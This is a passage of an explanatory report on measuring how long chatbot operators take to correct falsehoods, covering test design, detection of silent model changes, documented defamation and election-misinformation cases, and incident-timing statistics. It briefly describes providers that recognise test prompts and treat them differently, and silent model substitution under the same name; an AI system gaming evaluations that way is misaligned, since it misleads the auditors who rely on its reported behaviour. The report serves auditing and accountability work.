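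The choice of wordings also determines how widely the result applies. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Staff can say with some confidence that the model passes their 100 wordings, but they can claim that it will answer the public correctly only if those wordings resemble the public's. Real questions from the logs are probably the best source, if privacy rules allow their use.

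### Comparing error rates before and after

A correction often makes the falsehood so much less frequent that the drop needs little analysis. In the invented counts for Marsh Lane Freight, the live product named Reeve in 59 of 100 answers, and staff expected the best pair of search changes to reduce that to 5. Any damage the correction does to other answers is harder to see because it is usually small.

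Suppose the control set has 200 questions, and the model gets 20 wrong before the correction and 28 afterwards. Treated as two separate samples, the error rate rose by 4 percentage points with a margin of 6.4 points either way, so the rise could easily be chance. But the questions were the same both times, and staff can compare them one by one. Say 19 were wrong in both runs, 1 went from wrong to right, and 9 went from right to wrong. If $d_i$ is the change on question $i$, the standard error of the average change is

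$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(d_i)}{n}}$$

which gives a margin of about 3.1 points. The rise of 4 points now lies outside it. When so few answers have changed, an exact calculation is safer. If the correction did no net harm, each changed question would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would happen only about 2% of the time. The correction has probably done some damage, and staff know which nine answers to read.

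Evaluators who ask each question several times should average the repeats before calculating the differences between the old and new versions. They should also run both versions side by side if both are still available. Otherwise, a change in the search index between the two runs could look like an effect of the correction.

### Testing from outside

Osei cannot see the operator's tests, and the operator has an interest in passing them, so he may want someone else to check. Outsiders often test through the API, because a program can send it hundreds of questions quickly. Most people use the website or app, which can behave differently from the API.

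Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to the APIs and websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Across nine sets of questions, the API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average, and repeated answers agreed 2.1 points more often. The researchers could not fully confirm that each website used the same model as the API. Adding publicly circulated system prompts to the API requests made the answers about as inconsistent as the websites' but hardly changed the accuracy gap. The seven systems ranked almost the same both ways on a test of factual knowledge, but rankings can stay the same even when every system makes more errors. The researchers kept search off as far as they could, and the API and website answers could differ more with it on.

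A model's behaviour can differ between the chat interface and the API far more than its accuracy does. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), the older GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT interface as through the API. An outsider who has tested only the API should therefore not report that ChatGPT has corrected an error.

Wang and colleagues' procedure would also suit testing a correction. They turned off memory and personalisation, opened a new chat for every question, sent the matching API request within seconds and repeated everything five times. They asked at most 150 questions every three hours, so a test of 300 would take about six hours. The operator's terms may forbid automated use of the website, in which case someone would have to enter the questions by hand.

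An operator can also correct only the questions in the complaint, deliberately or not. When Google removed two liver-test overviews, reworded searches still produced them at first. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers the worse case of a provider that recognises test prompts and treats them differently. One protection is to keep most of the test questions secret, as Kelly and colleagues do with 432 of their 544. Osei's tester could send the operator only the few questions it needs to reproduce the error. The tester should also save every answer with its time and settings, since companies may dispute the findings, as they did after Full Fact's trial (see documented cases).

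### Detecting silent changes

A test result describes the system on the day of the test. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that a provider can redirect requests to another model under the same name, and nothing in the response shows it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT-5 that was repeated two months later through the same API name. The balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The same paper also cites a study of 2023 models in which the same version gave different answers to 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions, so a few different answers don't prove that anything has changed.

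Asking 300 questions every hour would be expensive, but changes to a model can be detected more cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests a single token and compares its reported probability with earlier values. The method can detect one step of fine-tuning and costs a thousandth as much as earlier methods. It works only if the API reports probabilities, and many don't.

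A later method needs only the text of the answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model usually begins its answer the same way every time, but on these prompts either token can appear. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, and one token then takes over. The method has three steps:

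1. Send many very short prompts three times each, and keep up to five that produce more than one first token.
2. Ask each of these 50 times to record the normal mix.
3. Later, ask each one three times and compare the new mix with the old.

Three answers to one prompt are too few to show that a model has changed. Even if nothing has changed, when two tokens are equally likely, only one of them will appear in the three answers a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore averaged over the prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They checked 53 API services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected a small Mistral model's requests to a different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per service per year, but the study covered only inexpensive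 services. The method also failed on two services whose reasoning text was hidden.

A provider could also send only some requests to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to detect this. A legitimate change of settings tends to shift all the answers a little, whereas partial substitution leaves most unchanged and adds a few that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. The risk for a correction is that the diverted requests go to a model that still names Reeve.

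These alarms detect that a model or its settings may have changed, not that a falsehood has returned, and most changes will have nothing to do with Marsh Lane Freight. They can also miss the change that matters, because a monitor on the API won't detect that the old trade directory is back in the chatbot's search index. An alarm is a good reason to rerun the questions about Osei, but they are still worth running when no alarm has gone off.

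### Retesting after every release

Any release can undo a correction. New weights may lack the fact, a shorter system prompt may omit the line that corrects the falsehood, and a rollback may restore an older version of either. Changes to filters, routing or the search index can also undo a correction, as can removing a temporary mitigation. A retest after that removal shows whether the correction holds without the mitigation.

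*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of questions and on a fresh one. The fixed set makes versions comparable, and the fresh set reveals corrections that work only for familiar questions. *RADE* also proposes measuring drift as the share of requests on which two versions produce different types of outcome, such as an answer and a refusal. That measure alone would miss the return of Reeve's name, because "Ann Reeve" and "Tom Osei" are both answers, so testers also need to mark the content of the answers.

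Businesses that build on the API have to run their own tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes an automatic gate that blocks a new model version until it passes them. A freight broker could include the question about Osei in its tests. However, the gate can't stop a change that the provider makes without changing the model's name.

Repeating the full test for every old correction would soon become impractical. An operator with 200 corrections a month has 2,400 after a year, and asking 300 questions about each would mean 720,000 answers per release. A retest can start much smaller, because a lost correction usually brings back a high error rate. If the old falsehood returns in 60% of answers, five differently worded questions will miss it only about 1% of the time. Asking five questions about each correction takes 12,000 answers. If the corrected facts have a remaining error rate of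 1%, about 118 of them will show an error by chance and need the full test, which adds about 35,000 answers, for a total of about 47,000. If a correction is only partly lost and the falsehood returns in 10% of answers, five questions will miss it 59% of the time, so staff should also rotate the full test through all the corrections over several releases.

The answer key needs checking as well. If Osei leaves the firm in March, a model that still names him will pass every retest until someone updates the expected answer.

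## How long corrections have taken in documented cases

Most public evidence on correction times comes from court papers, official letters and news reports. These were mostly written to win a dispute or warn the public, so they give more careful dates for a chatbot's wrong answers than for its first correct ones. The table lists the cases with the most useful dates, including two from earlier sections.

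| Case | First seen | Operator notified | Last seen wrong | First known change | Days from notification | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews link a Munich publisher to fraud | 20 January 2026 | 2 February 2026 | 10 February 2026 | Probably by 23 April 2026 | 8 to 80 | New overview warns against the confusion |
| Meta AI places Robby Starbuck at the Capitol riot | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2024 | 21 April 2025 | Refusals by 11 April 2025, in text only | More than 259 | Unspecified "enhancements", then refusals |
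| ChatGPT calls Brian Hood a criminal | By March 2023 | 21 March 2023 | Unknown | April 2023 | 11 to 28, on one account | Name block, and a corrected newer version |
| Grok gives false ballot deadlines | 21 July 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | 31 July 2024 | Unknown (10 from first seen) | Unknown |
| Meta AI denies the shooting of Donald Trump | July 2024 | Unknown | About 30 July 2024 | By 30 July 2024, in part | Unknown | Refusals, then updated answers |
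| Google's AI Overviews mislead on liver tests | Early 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | By 11 January 2026 | Unknown (at most 9 from press coverage) | No overview for two phrases |
| Gemma invents an allegation against Marsha Blackburn | By 30 October 2025 | 30 October 2025 | Unknown | 31 October 2025 | 1 | Google removes Gemma from AI Studio |

Nobody published error rates from both before and after any of these changes, so none of the rows gives a full time to correction. Some cases are also censored, meaning outsiders know only that the correction took longer than some known time or happened between two checks.

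### The Munich publisher

The Munich case has the clearest starting date because the regional court's judgment, LG München I (2026), sets out the correspondence. The plaintiffs were a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of the publisher's online shop together with the German word for a fraud scheme, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview answered yes and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. A second search on 26 January produced a differently worded overview with similar accusations.

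Google's system had confused the publisher with other companies. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about one of those companies, but the warning didn't mention the publisher.

The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February and also sent the letter by email. The same day, Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to a web form. The lawyers resubmitted the complaint through the form, apparently also on 2 February, since Google gave that date in court. According to the plaintiffs, a search on 10 February still returned largely similar text. On 24 February, 22 days after the first letter, Google asked for more information.

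The overview later changed to warn readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company mentioned in similar contexts, but the court gave no date for this change. The wrong text was still appearing on day 8, and Google argued in the proceedings that it no longer appeared. If Google made that argument by the hearing on 23 April, the change came by day 80. Otherwise, it came no later than the judgment on 28 May, day 115.

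Google denied that it had known of a clear error. It argued that the complaint didn't explain why the statements were untrue, and pointed to bad online reviews of the publisher. The delay is still better measured from 2 February. The court noted that Google could have compared the overview with the pages the overview cited, and had not done so even after the complaint. An employee who opened the law firm's article would have seen that it was about someone else. Counting from Google's request for more information instead would reduce the upper bound from 80 days to 58.

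It is less clear whether Google corrected anything deliberately. Google attributed the change to a revision "through machine learning", without describing any particular step. The overviews had already varied between 20 and 26 January, so a single good one is weak evidence of a lower error rate. The court found that the old statements could appear again and prohibited Google from repeating most of them.

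The publisher had objected to ten statements, and the court prohibited eight. It rejected the objection to one statement because the publisher had offered no evidence that it was false, and the objection to another because neither overview contained it. Anyone measuring the error rate in such a case would need to score each statement separately, because a new overview could drop the claim about fraud but keep the one about unanswered letters.

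### Starbuck's complaint against Meta

*Complaint* (Starbuck, 2025) gives a much longer record. Robby Starbuck, an American campaigner against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025. His complaint is one side's account, but it quotes Meta's emails and includes screenshots of many of the answers.

On 5 August 2024 a stranger on X posted a screenshot of output from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, that placed Starbuck at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. He had been at home in Tennessee. When he questioned the chatbot himself, its output also included a claim that police had arrested him for a misdemeanour. That afternoon he posted a complaint on X and tagged several Meta executives, and his lawyer sent Meta's chief legal officer a letter with screenshots.

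Meta's outside lawyer replied on 8 August that an investigation was under way. The next day, an email from a Facebook support address told Starbuck's lawyer that Meta didn't understand how it could be responsible, and suggested contacting whoever had posted the content. As in Munich, the first replies came from different parts of the company and were inconsistent. Starbuck's side sent more examples on 10 and 12 August. On 23 August, Meta's lawyer said the company had made "enhancements" to prevent inaccurate answers about him and considered the matter closed.

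Meta would therefore have recorded a correction time of 18 days. But Starbuck alleges that the chatbot told a relative and a colleague the same falsehood on or before 4 December, about 121 days after his first complaint. By 11 April 2025, day 249, the chatbot refused to answer direct questions about him. But when Starbuck asked who had changed diversity policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply, it named him, and its next answer linked him to the riot again.

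On 21 April, day 259, a colleague tried Meta AI's voice feature, which Meta had launched the previous September. It repeated the falsehood and also falsely claimed that Starbuck had pleaded guilty and promoted Holocaust denial. Starbuck gives no later date on which every version of the chatbot was right.

The measured time to correction in this case depends heavily on which questions and products a tester includes. A tester who only typed direct questions in mid-April would have found no falsehood, but one who also tried the voice feature would have found one. Starbuck argues that even the typed refusals harmed him, because they could make users wonder what he had done to deserve a ban.

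Starbuck's lawsuit against Meta is unlikely to reveal when the company fixed the error, because the case ended in a settlement. The two sides reached it in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and invented claims in its AI, according to *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a survey of AI defamation disputes by 報新聞, a Taiwanese company that sells reputation services.

Starbuck's later case against Google provides even fewer dates. He sued in October 2025 over false accusations of sexual assault and other crimes. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a judge refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. The ruling didn't decide whether Google was liable. Google had notice of the accusations through the lawsuit by October 2025 at the latest, but the news reports don't establish when he first complained or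 whether Google's products stopped making the accusations.

### Brian Hood's 28 days

Accounts of the Hood case agree that his lawyers wrote to OpenAI on 21 March 2023 and gave it 28 days, until 18 April, to correct ChatGPT's claims about him (Kitco, *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content*, 2023). Ars Technica reports that OpenAI agreed in April, within the deadline, to filter the claims, which was between 11 and 28 days after the letter.

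Hood's account is less favorable to OpenAI. He told The Courier, an Australian newspaper, that it had been hard to work out whom to write to. He said OpenAI ignored the letter at first and, after several reminders, sent an aggressive reply that relied on a small disclaimer on its website. By his account, OpenAI later corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message, but he gave no dates for these changes. Both accounts could be true, since four weeks is enough time for Hood's side to send reminders and for OpenAI to change its position.

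The main source for the block's starting date is Benj Edwards, the Ars Technica reporter. He first noticed the block in mid-2023, and in a comment on Techdirt he insisted that it dated from April and followed a settlement with Hood. Panichi (2024), in *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*, also reports a settlement, which Hood's lawyer confirmed in February 2024. Gizmodo Australia quotes Hood as saying that he "did not launch court action". These accounts are compatible, because a threatened claim can be settled without a lawsuit, but they don't establish when users stopped seeing the falsehood.

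Reports differ on what replaced the false claim about Hood. He described a newer version as corrected, but Ars Technica found in December 2024 that ChatGPT still stopped mid-response when it reached his name. Perhaps the newer model gave the right answer, but the old block in ChatGPT kept users from seeing it. Turley (2024) writes in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that a similar block on his own name lasted more than a year.

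### Grok and Meta AI in July 2024

Joe Biden withdrew from the US election on 21 July 2024. Within hours, people were sharing an answer from Grok that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, which would have prevented the Democrats from putting a new candidate on the ballot there. None of the nine deadlines had passed. In a letter to Elon Musk, the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) and four counterparts in other states wrote that Grok had repeated the claim until 31 July.

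The error was in circulation for the ten days between these dates. The time to correction is unclear, because the officials did not state when X, which ran Grok, first heard of the error. Their letter cannot have been the first notice, since it is dated 5 August, five days after the correction. If someone had alerted X on 24 July, for example, the time to correction would have been seven days.

In their letter, the officials asked X to guard against future errors by sending users with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by their national association. *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* (Fernando, 2024) reports that by 26 August, Grok was placing a link to Vote.gov ahead of its election answers. X made that change within 21 days of the letter, and the officials accepted Vote.gov as a trustworthy alternative. The link gave users a reliable place to check Grok's answers but didn't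 correct them.

Correcting Grok also could not remove the copies of its answer that people had already posted. Only paying subscribers could use the chatbot at the time, but the officials estimated that these posts had reached millions of people. Even if the chatbot rarely made errors by 1 August, that would not have helped someone who had read one of the posts in July.

Meta, by contrast, acted before Meta AI had given many wrong answers about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump on 13 July 2024. It expected confusion and conspiracy theories in the early reports, so it programmed the chatbot not to answer questions about the shooting. Kaplan (2024) writes in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* that Meta later replaced the refusals with updated answers and "should have done this sooner". The chatbot still gave wrong answers in a small number of cases, sometimes denying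 that the shooting had happened.

Fox News' *Trump says Mark Zuckerberg called to apologize about photo of assassination attempt* dates the statement by Meta vice president Kaplan to 30 July, so some users could still get the falsehood about 17 days after the assassination attempt. Kaplan gave no dates for the refusals, the updated answers or the first complaint. His account is useful mainly because operators rarely admit that they left a mitigation in place too long.

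### Full Fact's trial

All these cases became known because somebody complained. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing models more systematically. Just before publishing each fact check, its reporters asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok a neutral question about the claim, and they asked again after publication. Most of the claims concerned pictures or videos, such as an AI-generated image of a broken window on a Ryanair plane.

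Full Fact identified 39 major errors in the first five months. In some cases the chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing the new fact check. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all initially described the Ryanair image as real but later gave the right answer. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro continued to describe a fake Artemis II picture of Earth as real, and Grok still described an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest as real.

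In one case, a corrected answer contained a new error. Grok had falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, a statement that the UK had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok's answer no longer attributed the quotation to him but wrongly stated that he was not the mayor. A tester who checked only for the original quotation would have recorded the correction as successful.

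These results don't give a reliable correction rate because Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it repeated. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after, and some entries name several models. Counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication. Full Fact describes at least ten of these as later corrected and six as persisting, and doesn't report what happened to the rest. If it repeated only the questions behind those 16 answers, the correction rate is 10 of 16, or about 63%. If it repeated all the questions and listed every remaining error, the rate is 54 of 60, or 90%. Chance may inflate both rates, since an unchanged model can be wrong on the first try and right on the second.

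The companies raised other objections. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used the API, which differs from ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images and videos themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that most people don't use Gemini through a developer channel. It said that when it tried the same claims on the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. X didn't respond.

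The objection about the API is reasonable, and so is the one about links, because a model that can't open a post has to guess what the picture shows. Google's complaint about old models is only partly right. Two of the three models were from the older 2.5 generation, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro also still made two of its errors after the fact checks appeared. Google ran its own test after Full Fact contacted it, when the chatbot could already find fact checks, so the result can't show that the website would have given the right answers before the fact checks were published.

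This trial can measure how quickly a public correction reaches a chatbot, mostly through search. Even a perfect version would not measure time to correction, because it measures from when Full Fact publishes an article, and the operator may not have been told about the error. It would be easy to add a second group of errors that Full Fact also reported to the operators. Comparing the two groups would show whether reporting errors to operators makes a difference.

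### Why NewsGuard's audits measure something else

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims from the news. Its results would show how well operators correct known falsehoods from one year to the next only if NewsGuard retested the chatbots on the same claims.

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that each audit tests claims in the month when they are spreading, so the claims generally differ from one year's audit to the next. NewsGuard warns that repeating an audit weeks or months later will probably give different results, partly because chatbots begin to cite new reporting that debunks the claims.

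The audits thus measure susceptibility, or how readily a chatbot accepts a fresh falsehood. A chatbot could repeat 30% of the tested claims one August and 30% of a new set the next August, whether its operator had corrected every claim in the first set within a week or none of them.

NewsGuard's scores are hard to use for this purpose for two other reasons. NewsGuard asks about each claim as an innocent user, as someone who already believes it and as someone trying to spread it, so an overall score reflects resistance to manipulation as well as factual accuracy. It also pools the results of all the chatbots, which hides any difference between operators. NewsGuard could still get useful evidence on correction from its old claims if it repeated the innocent questions every week, published the results by chatbot and recorded when it told each operator about the error.

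### Which cases become public

The cases in the table are a poor sample of all corrections. Someone who complains about an error has little reason to sue or call a journalist if the operator fixes it two days later, but more reason if it persists for months.

Slow corrections can make up most of the publicly known cases even when they are a small share of all complaints, because slow cases may be more likely to become public. For example, an operator might resolve 900 of 1,000 complaints within a week and leave the other 100 unresolved for more than three months. If one in 1,000 of the quick cases and one in ten of the slow ones became public, the public would hear of about one quick case and ten slow ones. About 92% of the known cases would be slow, compared with 10% of all complaints.

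Fame, by contrast, tends to speed up correction. Meta's outside lawyer replied to Starbuck within three days, and Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio a day after a senator's letter. Ordinary people can't expect such quick responses. Complaints from famous people also get news coverage, which a chatbot can find. Starbuck's complaint includes answers in which ChatGPT and Grok rejected the claim about the riot and traced it to Meta AI's error. A search on Tom Osei would find no such coverage, so he would depend more on the operator.

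Legal costs also limit which cases are documented. Hood told The Courier that he gave up the idea of suing mainly because it would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. Other disputes are handled privately. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a man who said Microsoft's Bing had confused him with a convicted terrorist had to take his claim to arbitration. Settlements can end a case before either side has to produce records of what the operator changed and when.

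A lawsuit doesn't always follow a slow correction. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI over a false claim of embezzlement, and OpenAI says he never reported the error before going to court. If that is right, it would be unfair to count the time before the lawsuit as correction time, because the error hadn't been reported to OpenAI.

The biases therefore don't all point in the same direction, and averaging the cases in the table can't remove them. A complaint about a haulage firm probably lacks both the publicity that speeds up a correction and the lawsuit that documents a slow one. To estimate how long such complaints usually take, researchers would need a list of all of them, including those the operator resolved quickly and those the complainant abandoned.

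## Measuring time to correction

Even with a complete list of complaints, researchers would still have to choose which dates to count between. In Starbuck's case, the time to correction could be 18 days or more than 259, depending on that choice. Gaikwad's Internet-Draft, published in August 2026, is the most detailed attempt to name the events in such a case. An Internet-Draft is a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

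### The events to record

The table gives the main events in Gaikwad's usual order, with invented dates for Tom Osei's complaint.

| Event | What happens | Marsh Lane Freight |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | Answers first become wrong | 9 November 2026 at the earliest, when Osei took over |
| Detection | A monitoring system raises a signal | Absent |
| Notification | The information reaches someone responsible | 1 December |
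| Routing | The team that carries out the response gets the case | 3 December |
| Confirmation | Staff decide that the error is real and classify it | 2 December |
| Mitigation | A temporary measure reduces what users see | 3 December |
| Recovery | Users get acceptable answers again | 5 December |
| Reversion | The temporary measures are gone and the answers stay correct | 15 February 2027 |

The order can vary. Here, staff confirmed the error before they knew that the search team should handle it. Diagnosis, when staff establish the cause, can come before the mitigation or months after recovery, or it may never happen. Closure, when the operator ends its response, is also a separate event.

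No monitor noticed the wrong name, so the operator records detection as absent. Entering 1 December instead would suggest that its monitoring had worked.

Time to correction is four days in this case, from notification to recovery. Gaikwad defines recovery by what users experience and doesn't require a test, so the operator should also report the date a test confirmed it. The prompt line and the store entry then stay in place for another 72 days, until a new model has learned Osei's name. Gaikwad notes that this period between recovery and reversion is often the longest part of an incident. An operator that reports only the four days hides the fact that it still depends on a temporary measure after recovery.

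### Reporting the intervals

Gaikwad's main rule is to name both endpoints of every interval. The common abbreviation MTTR leaves both unspecified. The R can stand for repair, recover, restore, resolve or respond, and Gaikwad lists three intervals that people call MTTR. In Osei's case, an operator could report an MTTR of 2 days (notification to mitigation), 4 days (notification to recovery) or 72 days (recovery to reversion).

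Using a mean also causes trouble. Suppose an operator corrects nine errors in 2 days each and a tenth in 100 days. The mean is 11.8 days. If the next quarter has no such long case, the mean drops to 2 days, which looks like a large improvement even though the operator handled typical errors as before. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report on reliability engineering, Davidovič used simulations and statistical analysis to show that such averages are poorly suited to judging trends or making decisions about incidents.

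Gaikwad therefore recommends that operators report a median with every set of intervals, plus a higher percentile if there are enough incidents. Gaikwad also requires them to report the number of incidents. Operators may not report a 90th percentile for fewer than ten incidents or a 95th for fewer than twenty, because in a smaller set that percentile is just the longest interval. They should call that figure the maximum.

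The operator also has to report each segment separately. It may add a total, such as the four days for Osei, but only alongside the parts, because a total alone doesn't show where the time went. If approval always takes two days, better monitoring can't shorten that segment. A total can also hide an improvement, since an operator that halves the time it takes to notice an error spares users many wrong answers without changing its time from notification to recovery.

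An automatic filter can act before any person knows about an error, so its times shouldn't be averaged with those of measures that staff applied. Gaikwad keeps the two separate for this reason.

The draft is one author's work in progress, sets no targets and expires on 12 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. Gaikwad also says the resulting values are not comparable between operators. This seems right for figures from operators' own records, because each operator decides what counts as an error and sees a different share of its errors. But an outsider could make a fairer comparison, at least for a chosen set of falsehoods, by reporting them to several operators on the same day and asking each chatbot the same questions every day afterwards.

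### Errors that nobody notices

Intervals that start at notification leave out errors that are never reported to anyone responsible. Suppose a chatbot repeats 100 falsehoods. Forty concern well-known subjects and take 2 days each to correct after notification, while 60 concern obscure subjects and take 20 days each. If the operator hears about all 100, its median time to correction is 20 days. If it hears about all 40 well-known ones but only 10 of the obscure ones, the median falls to 2 days, even though its staff work no faster.

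Gaikwad writes that reported intervals shorten as the share of noticed errors falls, but this depends on which errors go unnoticed. If people complain mainly about errors that persist, the errors missing from the data are short-lived and the reported median is too long. For chatbots, the reported median seems more likely to be too short, because a falsehood about a haulage firm is harder to notice and more likely to wait in a queue.

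The share of errors that go unnoticed could be large. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 public AI incidents and found that 19 had triggered no monitoring alert. People discovered those through audits, manual reviews or complaints. Since all 36 became public, the figure doesn't measure how many errors nobody ever finds. *FailureAtlas* (2026) argues that in the software that serves language models, faults that produce no error message are under-represented in bug trackers and reliability figures because few operators can detect them.

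Gaikwad asks operators to publish an estimate of this share, or to state that they have none. An operator can estimate it by comparing its own list with errors that outsiders have found. If outsiders document 40 falsehoods and the operator already knew of 10 of them, it notices roughly a quarter. This estimate is probably too high, because outsiders also tend to find the conspicuous errors.

Another way is to plant errors in a test copy of the system that no customer uses. *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026) defines what to measure, and *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026) gives the procedure. Testers introduce a fault at a recorded time, wait for the monitor to raise a signal, remove the fault and let the system settle. They repeat this at least 20 times under each set of conditions. They report the median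 and 95th percentile of the detection times and how many faults the monitor missed, since otherwise a monitor that catches one fault in ten could look fast. They also have to report false alarms, because making a monitor more sensitive can speed up detection but also cause more false alarms.

Those tests concern shifts in overall rates, such as the share of answers that the supplied documents don't support. A single false fact is much harder to detect. Suppose users ask about Marsh Lane Freight 20 times a day, 60% of the answers name Ann Reeve, and the monitor examines 1% of all answers. The monitor would examine one of these wrong answers about every eight days, and a single wrong answer is unlikely to trigger an alarm.

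### Errors that are still open

The operator also has to decide how to count errors it knows about but hasn't corrected. For example, suppose it corrected seven of ten known errors, on days 1, 2, 2, 5, 9, 14 and 30 after notification. The other three were still uncorrected when staff last checked them, on days 10, 40 and 60.

The seven corrected errors took a median of 5 days to correct. An operator could publish this figure with a count of seven under Gaikwad's rules, which don't allow an interval without an end date to be reported. The three open errors, which include the two longest cases, would be left out. Counting them as corrected on the day of the last check would be no better, since every error would then seem to be fixed by day 60. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026), which addresses the same problem in tests of detection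 software, rejects both methods. Counting open cases as finished underestimates how long they last, and dropping them discards known information, such as that one error lasted more than 60 days.

Medical researchers face this problem whenever a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They usually handle these censored cases with the Kaplan–Meier method, which Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, explain for cancer studies. For each day $t_j$ on which at least one correction happened, let $n_j$ be the number of errors known to be open just before it and $d_j$ the number corrected that day. The estimated share still open is then

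$$S(t_j)=S(t_{j-1})\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

starting from $S(0)=1$. For the ten errors, the calculation goes as follows.

| Day | Open just before | Corrected | Calculation | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 × 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 0.9 × 7/9 | 70% |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 0.7 × 6/7 | 60% |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 × 5/6 | 50% |
| 14 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 × 3/4 | 37.5% |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 0.375 × 2/3 | 25% |

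Five errors remain open after day 9, but only four enter the calculation on day 14, because one was last checked on day 10 and its status after that is unknown. That error still counts in every step through day 10.

The median is the first day on which the share still open is 50% or less, so it is 9 days instead of 5. This is the rule in IBM's *mean vs median survival time kaplan meier estimate*, and *Original Sin of npm* (2026) uses it to study how long security flaws in JavaScript packages go unfixed. The statistics program R uses a different rule when the share stays at exactly 50%, as it does here from day 9 to day 14. According to R Documentation's *Quantiles from a survfit object*, R reports the midpoint of that stretch, which would be 11.5 days. An operator should therefore state which rule it uses. If the share never falls to 50%, there is no median to report.

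The 25% still open after day 30 may matter more to a complainant than the median. With only ten errors, that estimate is very uncertain, and a common method gives a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 55%. The area under the curve over the first 60 days gives the average time an error stays open during that period, which is 22.4 days, compared with a mean of 9 days for the seven corrected errors alone.

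The method assumes that errors staff stop checking are as likely to be corrected later as those they keep checking. This assumption fails if staff stop checking the errors that are least likely to be corrected. The share of errors still open after day 30 is 30% if the error last seen on day 10 was never corrected, and 20% if the operator corrected it on day 11. An operator can avoid this uncertainty by checking every error until it is corrected.

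The median time to correction can hold steady while the share of cases left open grows, as happened in software security. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes over a billion records on security flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. In 2025, the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it held steady at 9 days, but 35% of cases were still open 28 days after the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. The two measures start at different events, and Abbasi's company, Qualys, sells tools for managing such flaws.

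The closest precedent for corrections of published facts comes from Wikipedia. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) followed 762 citations of retracted scientific papers. By October 2024, editors had corrected 484, and 278 remained uncorrected. The Kaplan–Meier median time to correction was 1,344 days, or about 3.7 years. This was measured from when a paper was both retracted and cited on the page, whether or not any editor knew of the retraction, so it is not strictly a time from notification.

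A program called RetractionBot flags these citations, but only if editors haven't already corrected them, so a simple comparison would make flagged citations seem to take longer to correct. Shi and colleagues therefore counted the time before each flag as unflagged time, and found that flagged citations were then corrected at a higher rate. An operator would need the same adjustment to learn whether reminders from complainants speed up corrections, because only errors that have already lasted a while get reminders.

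### When checks are far apart

The example assumes that staff know the exact day of each correction. Often they know only that the answer was wrong at one check and right at the next, as in the Munich case, where the correction came between 8 and 80 days after notification.

Suppose staff had checked the ten errors once a week and found that four were corrected in the first week, two in the second and one in the fifth. The median time to correction would be 14 days if they dated each correction to the check that revealed it, 10.5 days if they used the midpoint between checks, and 7 days if they used the last check that still showed the error.

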